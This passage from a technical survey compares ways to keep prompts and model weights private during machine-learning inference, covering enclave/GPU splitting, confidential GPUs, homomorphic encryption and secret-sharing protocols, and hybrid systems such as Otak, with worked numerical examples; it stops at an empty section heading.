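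The ratio is also specific to one small network and to the software of 2018. But even if Gazelle had been a hundred times faster, the enclave would still have been more than fifteen times as fast, so for a client who accepts the hardware assumption, the speed argument did not depend on the exact ratio.

### Splitting a language model

Language models are harder to split between an enclave and a GPU than image classifiers. They run once for every token (a word or part of a word) they generate, and every run passes data between the two many times. Slalom's precomputed masks also do not work for the attention step. Softmax, which takes little computation in a small classifier, takes much more in a language model because the attention matrix grows with the square of the prompt's length.

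*Securing Transformer-based AI Execution via Unified TEEs and Crypto-protected Accelerators* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents TwinShield, which aims to protect both the data and the model from the host. Earlier systems that split the work between the enclave and the GPU kept attention and softmax in the enclave. TwinShield sends these to the GPU too, offloading about 87% of the computation in total, and runs 4.0 to 6.1 times faster than earlier approaches. Because the enclave still does the remaining 13%, even an infinitely fast GPU would make inference only about 7.7 times faster than running it entirely in the enclave.

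TwinShield hides the inputs of linear layers with the same additive masks as Slalom. Where those masks fail, it multiplies values by secret numbers and shuffles them. In the simplest version of this method, multiplying (2, 4, 0) by 3 and shuffling could give (0, 6, 12), which still reveals that one value is zero and another is twice the third. In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) call TwinShield's combination ad hoc and open to algebraic attacks, and point out that Xue and colleagues give no security proof for it. They also note that TwinShield loses up to 1.9% accuracy by converting the model to whole numbers.

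SpliTEE has the narrower aim of hiding the user's prompt from a provider that owns the weights (arrangement A). It assumes that the GPU is semi-honest, so it has no integrity check. The enclave, an Intel TDX virtual machine, runs the normalisation steps, the attention products, softmax, the activation function and one linear layer per block. The GPU runs the other linear layers, including the ones that prepare the inputs to attention and the final one that scores each possible next token. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, the enclave offloads 169 operations in each pass through the network.

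As in Slalom, the enclave prepares and removes the mask. The main change is that it draws the mask from a bell curve instead of uniformly modulo a prime. Batan Arachchige and colleagues chose the size of the mask using differential privacy, a theory that limits how much a randomised output reveals about one item of the input. They calculated the most that each offloaded vector could change if one token changed, called its sensitivity Δ, and set the standard deviation of the mask to Δ/ε, so a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

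This method keeps the model in its usual decimal format but introduces rounding errors. A standard 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so if the enclave adds 10,000 to 0.1234567 and then subtracts it, the result is about 0.123. The linear layer that stays in the enclave does so because of these errors. Its input has 8,192 numbers per token, compared with 3,072 for most of the others, and a much higher sensitivity. It therefore needed so much noise that the rounding errors spoiled the output.

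Batan Arachchige and colleagues timed 45 prompts of about 100 tokens, with answers of 100 to 800 tokens. Running Llama entirely in the TDX machine took 14 times as long as on the unprotected GPU. An ordinary CPU took 13 times as long, so most of the slowdown came from using a CPU. SpliTEE took 8.4 times as long as the GPU. With Qwen3-4B, another small open model, an 800-token answer took almost 83 seconds in the TDX machine and at most 36 with SpliTEE. Splitting the model without noise was only about twice as fast as TDX alone, and adding noise increased the time by 8 to 9%.

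In tests, SpliTEE was up to 43% faster than a version that applied Slalom's masks to the same layers without Slalom's integrity check. None of the Slalom version's 100 answers matched the unprotected model's word for word, while SpliTEE matched 84 at ε = 1 and all 100 at ε = 10. Word-for-word matching exaggerates the harm, because a single changed token can alter everything after it. For example, both versions gave the right date, 30 March 1840, for the opening of the first railway station in Reading, England. The Slalom version also used the original code's eight-bit scaling, which Tramèr and Boneh had chosen for image classifiers, and a more precise conversion might do better.

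To test privacy, Batan Arachchige and colleagues trained a language model to reconstruct prompts from what the GPU receives. Without noise, about 72% of the tokens in its reconstructions appeared in the real prompt, and cleaning up the text with a second model raised this to 89%. With noise at ε = 1, the share was 13%, lower than the 22% overlap between two unrelated prompts. Reconstruction still failed at ε = 1,000 and succeeded at 2,500.

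The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. Distinguishing two prompts at a given privacy level is at least as hard as deciding whether a number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on that level, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best guess in that test is right about 69% of the time at level 1 and almost always at level 10. The level grows with the square root of the number of noisy vectors released, so for a 100-token prompt, ε = 1 per vector gives a level of 10 for one offloaded operation and about 130 for all 169. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that a full guarantee would count every operation, layer and generated token, but they did not do this because the noise required would be overwhelming. SpliTEE's privacy therefore depends on attacks failing, and the strongest attacker tested combined inputs from only one layer. Slalom avoids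 this problem because each uniform mask hides its value completely, however many masked values the GPU sees.

### Confidential GPUs

Split execution made sense because the only trusted chip was a slow CPU. With a confidential GPU, the fast chip can also be part of the trusted hardware. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), GPU support made trusted hardware practical for AI, and NVIDIA's platform is the most mature. Microsoft's Azure offers confidential inference as a preview, and smaller providers such as Tinfoil and NEAR AI Cloud run it in production.

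A confidential GPU works with a virtual machine on the CPU that is protected by Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. Phala's *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter*, a company blog post about such a service, describes how the two chips start up. The GPU's boot sequence verifies its firmware. The GPU and its driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, then authenticate each other and set up an encrypted channel through SPDM, a standard protocol. The GPU signs a report of its firmware version, boot status and loaded program, and the CPU signs another covering the operating system and the application.

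The client has to check both the CPU and GPU reports. If it checked only the CPU report, the host could connect the virtual machine to an ordinary GPU, whose memory the host can read. If it checked only the GPU report, the client would know nothing about the software that handles the prompt before it reaches the GPU.

After these checks, the client encrypts the prompt so that only the virtual machine can read it. The virtual machine decrypts the prompt in protected memory, encrypts it again with a key it shares with the GPU, and puts the ciphertext in ordinary memory, where the GPU can fetch it. The GPU decrypts it and runs every layer. The answer returns by the same route. The weights also enter through the encrypted channel, so a model owner who releases them only to an attested machine can hide them from the host.

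Data inside the GPU is not encrypted. The GPU's working memory sits in the same package as its processor, and the hardware blocks the host's software from reading it. Batan Arachchige and colleagues cite reports that this protects data less well than CPU enclaves, which encrypt main memory against physical attacks. CPU memory encryption has also become weaker. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that the first SGX processors also protected the integrity of encrypted memory with a tree of checks. Server designs replaced this with a simpler scheme that scales to terabytes but can turn identical data into identical ciphertext, which the TEE.Fail attack exploits.

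For inference, the arrangement removes most of the difficulties of Slalom and its successors. The GPU computes attention and softmax as usual, so they need no masking. The model keeps its decimal format, and the service needs no offline phase or stock of unmasking values that could run out under heavy load. Updating the model requires only loading the new weights and, if clients check a commitment to the weights, publishing a new commitment. As in Tramèr and Boneh's baseline, the host sees neither the input nor the weights, but here the computation runs on a GPU. Tramèr and Boneh expected trusted hardware to stay at least ten times less efficient. That was true of CPU enclaves in SpliTEE's tests, but the measured slowdowns of confidential GPUs on large models are far smaller.

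### Where splitting still helps

Many GPUs, including those in most phones and personal computers, have no trusted mode, so a model owner who wants to hide weights must not send them to the GPU in readable form. Running the whole model in a CPU enclave would avoid this, but Liu and colleagues explain that it is slow and needs a lot of protected memory. The enclave can instead disguise the weights before sending them to the GPU. SOTER, a system from 2022, multiplies a layer's weights by a secret number and reverses the scaling afterwards. With a secret of 3, the matrix [[2, 3], [1, −4]] becomes [[6, 9], [3, −12]]. For the input (3, 1), the GPU returns (27, −3), and the enclave divides by 3 to get the right answer, (9, −1). The scaling doesn't hide the ratios between the weights, since 6 to 9 is the same as 2 to 3.

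Later systems use more elaborate disguises or keep more of the model in the enclave. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) divides a language model by sensitivity. It keeps the non-linear steps, some of the attention and feed-forward layers, and the LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights that customise a model) in an SGX enclave, and sends the other matrix multiplications to the GPU in encrypted form. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes a common design that sends nearly all the matrix arithmetic out of the enclave and relies on the disguise to protect the model. Preparing the weights and recovering the output must take much less computation than the multiplication itself, or the enclave gains nothing by sending it out. Several of these disguises can be broken, including ArrowCloak, which Liu and colleagues attacked.

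Splitting can also reduce how much hardware and software the client must trust. With a confidential GPU, the trusted part includes the GPU, its firmware, its driver and the virtual machine's operating system. Batan Arachchige and colleagues complain that specifications for these GPUs are scarce, which makes their security hard to analyse. In Slalom, even if the GPU and its software are malicious, the masks hide the input and Freivalds' test catches almost any wrong result, as long as the enclave is not compromised. A confidential GPU's results have no such check, so a fault or backdoor in the GPU could change an answer without the client noticing.

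Some split systems check the GPU's work with hidden test inputs, according to Saini and colleagues. The enclave stores a few inputs whose outputs it already knows and mixes a random combination of them with the real data. For example, if it knows that W·(1, 0) = (2, 1) and W·(0, 1) = (3, −4), it can send (2, 5) and expect 2·(2, 1) + 5·(3, −4) = (19, −18). The check works only if the GPU cannot distinguish the test inputs from the real data.

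The benefit of a smaller trusted base depends on the arrangement. A client who trusts Intel's enclave but not NVIDIA's firmware could use Slalom's design, but would have to accept the offline phase and the slower CPU. The model owner in arrangement B could not use it, because Slalom gives the GPU the unencrypted weights.

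## The case for cryptography alone

Slalom works with an untrusted GPU but still needs one chip that can keep data secret. Gazelle, Delphi and their successors need no such chip. The client keeps the only key that decrypts its data, and the server works on ciphertexts, masked numbers and random-looking shares. An administrator who copies the server's entire memory can't learn the input from it, and neither can the company that made the chip.

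### What the guarantee rests on

Cryptographers prove that a protocol is private by describing a simulator, a program that is given only one party's input and output and produces messages that nobody can tell apart from the real ones. If such a program exists, that party can learn nothing from the real messages beyond its input and output. For Delphi's masked input, (27, 21), the simulator can draw two random numbers modulo 31, because the mask makes every pair equally likely. For a ciphertext, it can encrypt zeros.

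*EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a client-server system for transformers, applies this to a whole network. Its proof treats inference as a chain of steps, each with its own simulator, and replaces the real messages with simulated ones, one step at a time. Anyone who could tell the fully simulated run from the real one could also tell the real and simulated versions of some single step apart, which the security of that step rules out.

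The proofs depend on assumptions that anyone can examine. The main one behind modern homomorphic encryption is learning with errors. Given a few equations such as 3s₁ + 7s₂ = 45 modulo 101, a computer can quickly find s₁ and s₂. If someone adds a small random error to every right-hand side, and there are thousands of unknowns instead of two, no known method finds them in a feasible time. The problem is equally hard whoever owns the data centre. An enclave's secrecy also depends on the chip's design, the manufacturer's signing keys and the people who can reach the machine.

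Methods that disguise data without a security proof have a poor record. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), an audit of 62 systems, cites recent attacks that recovered model weights despite a shuffling defence and reconstructed inputs from the intermediate values of split models. A client whose medical records must stay private for decades has reason to prefer a proof, although a mathematical breakthrough against the proof's underlying assumption would also expose the data in any ciphertexts recorded earlier.

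Providers benefit too. Juvekar and colleagues point out that a company may not want to see its customers' inputs, because it could be liable if they leaked.

The usual objection to using cryptography alone is that it takes too much time and network traffic, and early systems did need a lot of both. CryptoNets took 297.5 seconds and 372 MB of traffic to classify a handwritten digit, although it could process thousands of digits in the same run. Two years later, Gazelle classified one in 30 milliseconds with 0.05 MB of online traffic. On a network for small colour photographs, MiniONN needed 72 seconds and 6.2 GB, and Gazelle needed about a twentieth of each.

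### Why ReLU costs so much

Gazelle achieved these gains by using a different cryptographic method for each type of layer. The number of multiplications in a matrix multiplication grows with the square of the input size, but none of them involves two encrypted values, so homomorphic encryption suits it. ReLU needs only a small circuit for each number, which suits garbled circuits because their traffic depends on circuit size.

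In Delphi, the server builds the garbled circuits and the client runs them. For every wire in a circuit, the server picks two random keys, one for 0 and one for 1. For each of the four possible pairs of input bits to an AND gate, the server encrypts the correct output key under the two matching input keys. It then shuffles the four results. The client holds only one key for each input wire, so it can decrypt only one of the four. This gives it an output key to use at the next gate, but it doesn't learn whether that key stands for 0 or 1.

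Later improvements shrank the table from four entries to two, hence the 256 bits per AND gate. Adding two 32-bit shares still takes about 32 AND gates, or 1 kB of tables. The circuit must then reduce the sum modulo p, test the sign and subtract a new mask.

Delphi sends the tables offline and the keys for the server's share online. In *DELPHI*, the paper presenting the system, Lehmkuhl, Srinivasan and colleagues measure the effect of each change separately on ResNet-32, an image classifier. Moving the homomorphic work offline reduced the online time from about 82 seconds to 13, but online traffic was still around 350 MB, almost none of it from the linear layers. ResNet-32 applies ReLU to roughly 300,000 numbers per image, so that is more than 1 kB per number.

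### Squares and Beaver triples

Delphi also replaced many of the ReLUs with a quadratic function, essentially a square, as CryptoNets had done throughout its network. Squaring a shared number means multiplying two secrets, which a Beaver triple makes possible.

Suppose the client and server hold shares of x = 3 and y = 4, modulo 31, and want shares of the product. In the offline phase they obtained shares of two random numbers, a = 10 and b = 25, and of their product c = 250, which is 2 modulo 31. Neither party knows a, b or c.

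| | Client's share | Server's share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 8 | 26 | 3 |
| y | 15 | 20 | 4 |
| a | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| b | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| c | 30 | 3 | 2 |

Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y, and sends the two results to the other. Both now know α = x − a = 24 and β = y − b = 10. These reveal nothing about x and y, because a and b are random and serve only once. The product follows from multiplying out the brackets:

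xy = (a + α)(b + β) = c + αb + βa + αβ.

Since α and β are public, each party can compute its share alone. The client computes 30 + 24·20 + 10·4 + 24·10 = 790, which is 15 modulo 31. The server leaves out the last term, so that it is counted only once, and gets 3 + 24·5 + 10·6 = 183, which is 28 modulo 31. The shares add up to 43, which is 12 modulo 31, the product of 3 and 4. Each party sent two small numbers, but squaring a number would take only one from each, because a and b can be the same.

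Networks are harder to train with squares than with ReLUs. Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that removing ReLUs without replacing them reduced accuracy by more than 10%, so the network needed a non-linear step there. Delphi's planner searches for a mixture of ReLUs and squares that keeps accuracy above a given threshold. The training blends the squares in gradually and limits the size of each update. The most efficient mixture lost less than 2% in accuracy.

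*Delphi* (Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2020) reports that moving the homomorphic work offline and changing the network cut ResNet-32's online time from about 82 seconds with Gazelle to 3.8 seconds, a 22-fold improvement, and its traffic from about 560 MB to 60 MB. The first change accounted for about a factor of six of the speedup, though the parties still have to do the offline work, and the second accounted for the rest.

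Such mixed gains are normal in this field. Das and colleagues audited 62 papers and found that better protocols contributed to the reported gains in 49, but that no headline speedup came from the protocol alone. Lighter models, looser approximations, faster hardware or a different way of counting always contributed too. Cryptographic inference has become orders of magnitude more efficient, but only part of that improvement comes from better cryptography.

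### Multiplying two secret matrices

Triples also solve the problem that attention poses for precomputed masks. Attention multiplies a matrix Q (the queries) by the transpose of a matrix K (the keys), and the parties can mask both. They prepare shares of random matrices A and B and of the product A·Bᵀ, then reveal Q − A and K − B to each other and apply the same identity. Each party can compute its share of the terms that mix one matrix's mask with the other's data, because it needs only a revealed matrix and its own share of the mask.

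One matrix triple covers the whole product of Q and K. For a prompt of 128 tokens and an attention head 64 numbers wide, Q and K contain 8,192 numbers each, and their product takes 1,048,576 multiplications. Each party would send about two million numbers if every multiplication used a separate triple, but it sends 16,384 with a matrix triple.

Transformers also need softmax, layer normalisation and GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. These functions involve exponentials, division and square roots, and Das and colleagues find that they account for most of the overhead of private transformer inference. GELU requires especially heavy communication in multiparty computation, while layer normalisation is the hardest to compute under homomorphic encryption because of its inverse square root.

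### Four families of successors

The systems that followed Delphi differ mainly in who does the computing.

| | Who must be online | Prepared before the input | What the parties learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption plus two-party protocols (Cheetah, Iron, BOLT, BumbleBee) | client and server, at every layer | keys and a stock of random oblivious transfers | client: the answer and the network's layout; server: nothing beyond sizes |
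| Function secret sharing (SIGMA) | client and server; the dealer works only beforehand | single-use keys for every non-linear step, and triples | as above; the dealer knows the masks but sees no masked values |
| Three-party secret sharing (PUMA) | three servers; the client only sends shares and collects the result | shared random seeds and shares of the weights | client: the answer; each server: the network's layout |
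| Non-interactive homomorphic encryption (NEXUS, THOR, MOAI) | the server alone, once it has the encrypted input | the client's public evaluation keys | client: the answer; server: nothing beyond sizes |

### Cheetah: polynomials and oblivious transfer

Gazelle spends much of its time moving numbers between the slots of a ciphertext. In *Cheetah*, Huang, Lu and colleagues estimate that such a move takes around 30 times as long as a homomorphic multiplication, and they avoid it by treating the data as polynomials.

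Take the layer W = [[2, 3], [1, −4]] and the input (3, 1) again. The client writes its input as the polynomial 3 + X and encrypts it. The server writes its weights, with each row reversed, as 3 + 2X − 4X² + X³. One homomorphic multiplication gives an encryption of

(3 + X)(3 + 2X − 4X² + X³) = 9 + 9X − 10X² − X³ + X⁴.

The layer's output is the coefficient of X, 3·2 + 1·3 = 9, and the coefficient of X³, 3·1 − 1·4 = −1. The other coefficients would reveal the weights. For example, the constant term, 9, is the client's 3 times the weight 3. The server therefore extracts only the two output coefficients, each as its own small ciphertext, and adds a random number to each. Working modulo 32, it might add 20 and 5. The client then decrypts (29, 4) and the server keeps (12, 27), which are shares of (9, −1). In the real protocol, the random numbers come from the ciphertext's much larger range, so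 they also hide the noise, but the shares may add up to a result that is off by one.

The polynomial method works with any modulus, while Gazelle's slots require a prime. Cheetah uses a power of two because this cuts traffic in the comparison protocols it builds on by 40 to 60%.

For ReLU, the parties need the sign of a number that neither of them knows. Modulo 32, the numbers from 16 to 31 stand for negative values, so the sign is the top bit of the five-bit sum of their shares. For the first output, the server holds 12 (01100 in binary) and the client holds 29 (11101). Their top bits are 0 and 1, and the remaining four bits are 12 and 13. These add up to 25, which is more than 15, so a 1 carries into the top position. The top bit of the sum is 0 + 1 + 1 modulo 2, which is 0, so the output is not negative. For the second output, the shares 27 and 4 have top bits 1 and 0, and remainders 11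 and 4. The remainders add up to 15, so nothing carries, the top bit is 1 and the output is negative.

Only the carry requires cooperation. Adding the server's 12 and the client's 13 produces a carry if 12 is greater than 15 − 13 = 2, so the parties must compare the server's 12 with the client's 2 without revealing either number. This is Yao's millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without saying how much they own. The server lists the answers to "is 12 greater than k?" for every k from 0 to 15, and flips them all if a secret random bit is 1. The client fetches the entry for k = 2 by oblivious transfer. Its entry and the server's random bit are shares of the answer, so neither party learns it. For longer numbers, the parties compare blocks of four bits and combine the results, since a number is larger if its top block is larger, or if the top blocks are equal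 and the rest is larger. The parties then use oblivious transfer again to multiply each output by the result of its sign test, which leaves them with shares of (9, 0).

Cheetah needs at most 352 bits of traffic to compare two 32-bit numbers, while CrypTFlow2, the 2020 system it builds on, needed up to 4,544. Most of the saving comes from a newer kind of oblivious transfer, in which the parties exchange a little data once and then expand it locally into a large stock of random transfers.

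Rescaling after each fixed-point multiplication was the other large source of overhead, because the parties hold the number only as shares. The method with the least overhead is for each party to shorten its own share. Suppose the parties hold the value 40 modulo 1,000 and want to drop the last digit. With shares of 610 and 430, the first party shortens its share to 61. The second reads its share as 430 − 1,000 = −570 and shortens it to −57, and the sum is 4, the correct result. But if the shares are 10 and 30, their sum does not wrap past 1,000, and the parties get 1 − 97 = −96. About 4% of the ways of splitting 40 cause this error.

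A larger modulus makes the error rarer. With Delphi's settings, the chance was about 1 in 500,000 per truncation, but the first convolution in ResNet50, a larger classifier, needs about 800,000 truncations. Huang and colleagues calculated a 78% chance of at least one such error in that layer. CrypTFlow2 removed both these errors and the harmless off-by-one errors, with a protocol that accounted for more than half of its traffic. Cheetah removes only the large errors. Over a wide-area network, it classified an image with ResNet50 in less than 2.5 minutes with 2.3 GB of traffic, while CrypTFlow2 needed more than 15 minutes and 30 GB.

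Iron, BOLT and BumbleBee split transformer computation in the same way. In EncFormer, a later system of this kind, the server multiplies the encrypted prompt by its weights to get the queries, keys and values, then multiplies the encrypted queries and keys together. It masks the resulting scores and the client decrypts them, so each party holds a share of them. The two parties compute softmax on the shares with multiparty computation and convert the result back into ciphertexts for the next multiplication.

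Zhu and colleagues found that these conversions had become a bottleneck. The encryption scheme they use, CKKS, stores complex numbers in its slots, but earlier systems sent only the real part. EncFormer puts a second number in the imaginary part, which halves the data sent at each conversion. Zhu and colleagues report 1.4 to 30.4 times less online traffic than three earlier hybrids on BERT and GPT-2, two small and fairly old language models. The largest reduction was relative to BOLT. Compared with BLB, the newest of the three, end-to-end latency improved by only 1.3 times on average.

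### SIGMA: a dealer and compressed tables

Oblivious transfer needs several rounds of messages for every comparison. SIGMA avoids most of them with a dealer that knows every mask in advance.

For each value inside the network, both computing parties see the value plus a mask, but only the dealer knows the mask. For example, suppose the numbers are modulo 8, with 4 to 7 standing for −4 to −1. If the value is 2 and the mask is 5, both parties see 7. The dealer does not know the value, but it can write down what ReLU should return for each of the eight numbers the parties might see. With a mask of 5, the table for 0 to 7 is (3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2). The dealer splits this into two random-looking tables, (6, 1, 4, 7, 2, 3, 5, 4) and (5, 7, 4, 1, 6, 5, 4, 6), and gives one to each party. Online, each party looks up entry 7. They get 4 and 6, which add up to the correct answer, 2 modulo 8, without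 exchanging a message. In practice, the dealer adds the mask for the next step to each entry of the table before splitting it, so the parties exchange their results once and continue.

For a 32-bit number, the table would have more than four billion entries, so function secret sharing compresses it. Comparisons and similar functions have a simple structure, which lets the dealer replace each half of the table with a short key from which a party can compute any single entry. The key's length grows with the number of bits in the input rather than the number of entries. More complicated functions such as GELU combine several comparisons with small lookup tables. For matrix products, the dealer supplies matrix triples.

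In the online phase, most of the work is local computation that runs well on GPUs. But each key can be used only once, so every inference uses up many keys, which the parties must store or receive just before use. The dealer must also keep the masks secret from both parties, because a server that had them could unmask every value in the network.

### PUMA: three servers

PUMA removes the need for triples by adding a third computing party. It splits each secret into three random pieces and gives each server two of them. One server alone learns nothing, but any two together could reconstruct everything.

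To multiply x = 3 by y = 4 modulo 31, the client might split x into 10, 20 and 4, and y into 7, 16 and 12. Server A holds the first and second pieces of each number, server B the second and third, and server C the third and first. The product xy is the sum of nine smaller products, and for each of them at least one server holds both factors:

- A computes 10·7 + 10·16 + 20·7 = 370, which is 29.
- B computes 20·16 + 20·12 + 4·16 = 624, which is 4.
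- C computes 4·12 + 4·7 + 10·12 = 196, which is 10.

These add up to 43, which is 12 modulo 31. Each server now holds only one piece of the result. To restore the two-piece arrangement, each adds a random number to its piece and sends the sum to one neighbour. The servers derive the random numbers from shared seeds so that the three sum to zero. For a matrix product, a server adds up all its terms for an entry before sending anything, so it sends one number per entry of the result, however many multiplications that entry took.

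PUMA approximates GELU differently across input ranges. It outputs zero for very negative inputs, leaves large positive inputs unchanged, and uses low-degree polynomials in between. The servers use secret comparisons to select the range.

The client only has to split its input and add up the pieces of the answer, so a phone could do it. The model owner can split the weights among the servers in the same way, so no single host sees them, unlike in Delphi or Cheetah. Three-party protocols have also been fast. Huang and colleagues cite one that ran ResNet50 more than 15 times as fast as CrypTFlow2. That speed depends on assuming that no two of the servers collude.

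### NEXUS, THOR and MOAI: one message each way

In the remaining family, the client encrypts its input, sends it and can disconnect until the answer is ready. The server computes the whole network under encryption, including the non-linear steps. CryptoNets had the same structure, but its network was too shallow to need bootstrapping.

Homomorphic encryption offers only addition and multiplication, so every non-linear function must be replaced by a polynomial. The server can find the sign of a number between −1 and 1 by applying (3x − x³)/2 repeatedly. Starting from 0.2 gives 0.296, 0.431, 0.607, 0.798, 0.943 and 0.995, which approach 1, while a negative number approaches −1. ReLU is then x multiplied by (1 + sign)/2. The server divides by repeatedly improving a guess. To find 1/5, it can start from 0.1 and replace each guess y with y(2 − 5y), which gives 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.199.

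Each round uses up some of the ciphertext's capacity. In CKKS, a ciphertext starts with a chain of prime factors in its modulus, and the server drops one factor after each multiplication to keep the numbers at the right scale. The sign function above takes two multiplications in sequence per round, so six rounds use up twelve factors. When the chain runs out, the server has to bootstrap. In essence, it runs decryption under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the client's secret key, and obtains a new ciphertext of the same numbers with most of its chain restored. A transformer needs many bootstrappings, and much of the research on these systems is about arranging the numbers in slots so that each bootstrapping refreshes as many as possible.

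This design works well over a slow connection and gives the client no messages between layers from which to infer the network's layout, but it requires more computation from the server. Zhu and colleagues compared EncFormer with non-interactive systems on BERT-base using the same encryption library, and found it 3.5 times as fast as THOR and 1.9 times as fast as Powerformer. Although they developed EncFormer themselves, it is plausible that hybrids are faster, since the client and server can compute softmax on shares instead of approximating it under encryption. Polynomial approximations can also reduce accuracy if a value falls outside the range they were fitted for.

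### Generating text with an encrypted cache

Most of these systems produce one answer from one complete input, such as a classification or a single next token. A chatbot produces tokens one at a time, and ordinary inference software speeds this up by storing the keys and values that attention has already computed for earlier tokens. A model that writes a 100-token answer to a 100-token prompt processes 199 tokens in total with this key-value cache and 14,950 without it, because it would otherwise start again from the beginning for each new token.

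*Secure Transformer Generation with Encrypted KV-Cache Reuse* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026) presents CryptoGen, which combines homomorphic encryption and secret sharing to keep the key-value cache encrypted on the server. BOLT's ciphertext packing makes this difficult because it puts the same feature of many tokens into one ciphertext. This is efficient for a long prompt, but generation adds only one token at a time, so each ciphertext would carry one useful number and thousands of empty slots.

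CryptoGen therefore keeps BOLT's packing for the prompt but puts all the features of a newly generated token in one ciphertext. Attention then has to multiply a new query by cached keys in both formats, so Zhang and colleagues designed a separate procedure for each. The client and server jointly refresh the cache's ciphertexts before the noise grows too large, which avoids bootstrapping, and the server packs the keys and values of new tokens together to keep the cache compact.

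For inputs of 128 to 512 tokens, CryptoGen was 4.4 to 7.6 times faster per token than earlier systems, and its latency and memory grew almost in proportion to the length of the text. The earlier systems had no encrypted cache and had to reprocess the text for every token, so CryptoGen's advantage grows with length and is weak evidence of how the underlying protocols compare. CryptoGen assumes a semi-honest server and does not check that the answer is correct.

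Cachemir, also from 2026, uses homomorphic encryption alone and plans its bootstrapping around the cache. The server can extend the cache without the client's help, but the two still exchange a message for every token if the client decrypts and chooses each one.

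## The case for combining the two

SIGMA gets much of its speed from a dealer, who must keep every mask secret. The dealer's triples and keys do not depend on the client's input or the weights, so an enclave can prepare them without seeing either. The computing parties then run the inference with cryptography. Supporters of combining the two argue that breaking the enclave would reveal only random numbers, and that the computing parties would no longer have to generate correlated randomness themselves, which is often the most resource-intensive part of the cryptography.

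Private inference can need much less network traffic when a trusted dealer supplies the Beaver triples. *FESC* (2026), a system for private inference on long texts, estimates that a 12-layer model needs 446 million triples for a 2,048-token input. A dealer would send 14.7 GB to distribute them, while two parties generating them by oblivious transfer would exchange about 134 GB. Some private transformer systems therefore assume a trusted third party, according to the survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025). Enclaves can replace this dealer. If each computing party has an enclave and the two enclaves share a secret seed, both can generate the same triples and give each party its shares, so almost nothing crosses the network.

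### Otak

*Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues, 2020) presents Otak, which runs small classifiers on two servers in different clouds, such as Microsoft Azure and Amazon AWS. The model owner splits the weights into additive shares, one for each cloud, and the client does the same with its input. Neither cloud learns the weights or the input unless the two combine their shares. Delphi hides the weights only from the client, so Otak suits arrangement B better. Like Delphi, Otak assumes both servers are semi-honest.

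Nawaz and colleagues start with an enclave that runs everything and move work out of it in three steps. The first step uses two servers, each with its own enclave, and keeps the enclaves out of the online phase. The two enclaves agree on a seed and generate Beaver triples for the linear layers. For each non-linear operation, they draw a mask and make a pair of function secret sharing keys. Each enclave gives its own server one key and one share of the mask.

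The lookup tables from the SIGMA example show how the servers use their shares of a value and a mask. Suppose the hidden value is 2 and the mask is 5, modulo 8. The servers hold 4 and 6 as shares of the value, and 6 and 7 as shares of the mask. Each server adds its two shares, which gives 2 and 5, and sends the result to the other. Both add the two results to get the masked value, 7, and look it up as before. A ReLU takes 8.3 KB of traffic between the clouds with garbled circuits and 18 bytes with Otak, but Otak uses 1.3 milliseconds of processor time instead of 0.45.

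The linear layers need little traffic because the weights don't change between queries. The servers reveal the masked weights to each other once, when the model loads, and reuse the mask. This is safe because the mask always hides the same weights. Each query then needs a fresh mask only for the layer's input.

The second step is to make the triples outside the enclaves, because making them takes a lot of code. Each server draws its own random shares of a vector **a** and a matrix B. This requires no coordination, since the sum of two random numbers is random. To get shares of their product, the servers encrypt their shares of **a** under a common public key and exchange the ciphertexts. Neither server has the whole secret key s, but each received a share of B·s when the model loaded. With that share and the encrypted **a**, each server can compute its share of the product without sending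 another message. This technique is called homomorphic secret sharing.

A ciphertext can hold 8,192 numbers, so Nawaz and colleagues pack several small triples into one. For a 128 by 128 matrix, the traffic is 16 times the size of the vector, compared with over 1,000 times for earlier methods. After this step the enclaves only generate keys, which takes about 1,300 lines of code. PRIVADO and TF Trusted, which run whole networks inside SGX, need about 19,000 and 38,000 lines respectively.

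In the third step, each server replaces its enclave with three from different vendors. Each vendor's two enclaves, one at each server, share a seed and draw one part of the mask. For example, the mask 5 could be 6 + 4 + 3 modulo 8. A vendor with a backdoor in its own chips might learn that its part is 6, but every mask from 0 to 7 would still be equally likely.

The three enclaves must now make keys for a mask that none of them knows, so they run a three-party protocol. Making a key mostly means stretching short random strings into longer ones with the AES cipher, which takes a lot of traffic inside the protocol. Nawaz and colleagues therefore cut each string into three blocks and give one to each enclave, which stretches its block in ordinary code. The combined result still looks random to anyone missing at least one block. This cut the traffic between the enclaves from 1.6 MB to 60 KB.

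The security proof covers an attacker who watches one server's ordinary machines and one vendor's enclaves at both servers. It assumes the attacker only watches, so it does not cover a backdoored enclave that departs from the protocol.

Nawaz and colleagues tested five networks for recognising images or speech. For the largest, ResNet-32, Otak sent 60 MB between the clouds and Delphi sent 6 GB. The 60 MB reported in Delphi's own paper covers only the online phase, after its planner had replaced many of the ReLUs. Nawaz and colleagues estimated that 1,000 ResNet-32 predictions would cost $302 with Delphi, $11 with Otak and one vendor, and $56 with Otak and three vendors. At their price of $0.05 per GB, bandwidth makes up about $300 of Delphi's total, so Otak's advantage would shrink if traffic became cheaper.

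Otak used up to 14 times as much processor time as the earlier systems and took up to 10.2 times as long as Delphi to answer. Part of the delay comes from hiding the weights, which Delphi's server can read. Accuracy on ResNet-32 was 68.3%, compared with 69.8% without privacy. The clouds offered only Intel SGX enclaves at the time, so the three-vendor tests used two SGX machines and an ordinary AMD machine. The timings therefore leave out any overhead that a real AMD enclave would have added.

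### What a broken dealer enclave reveals

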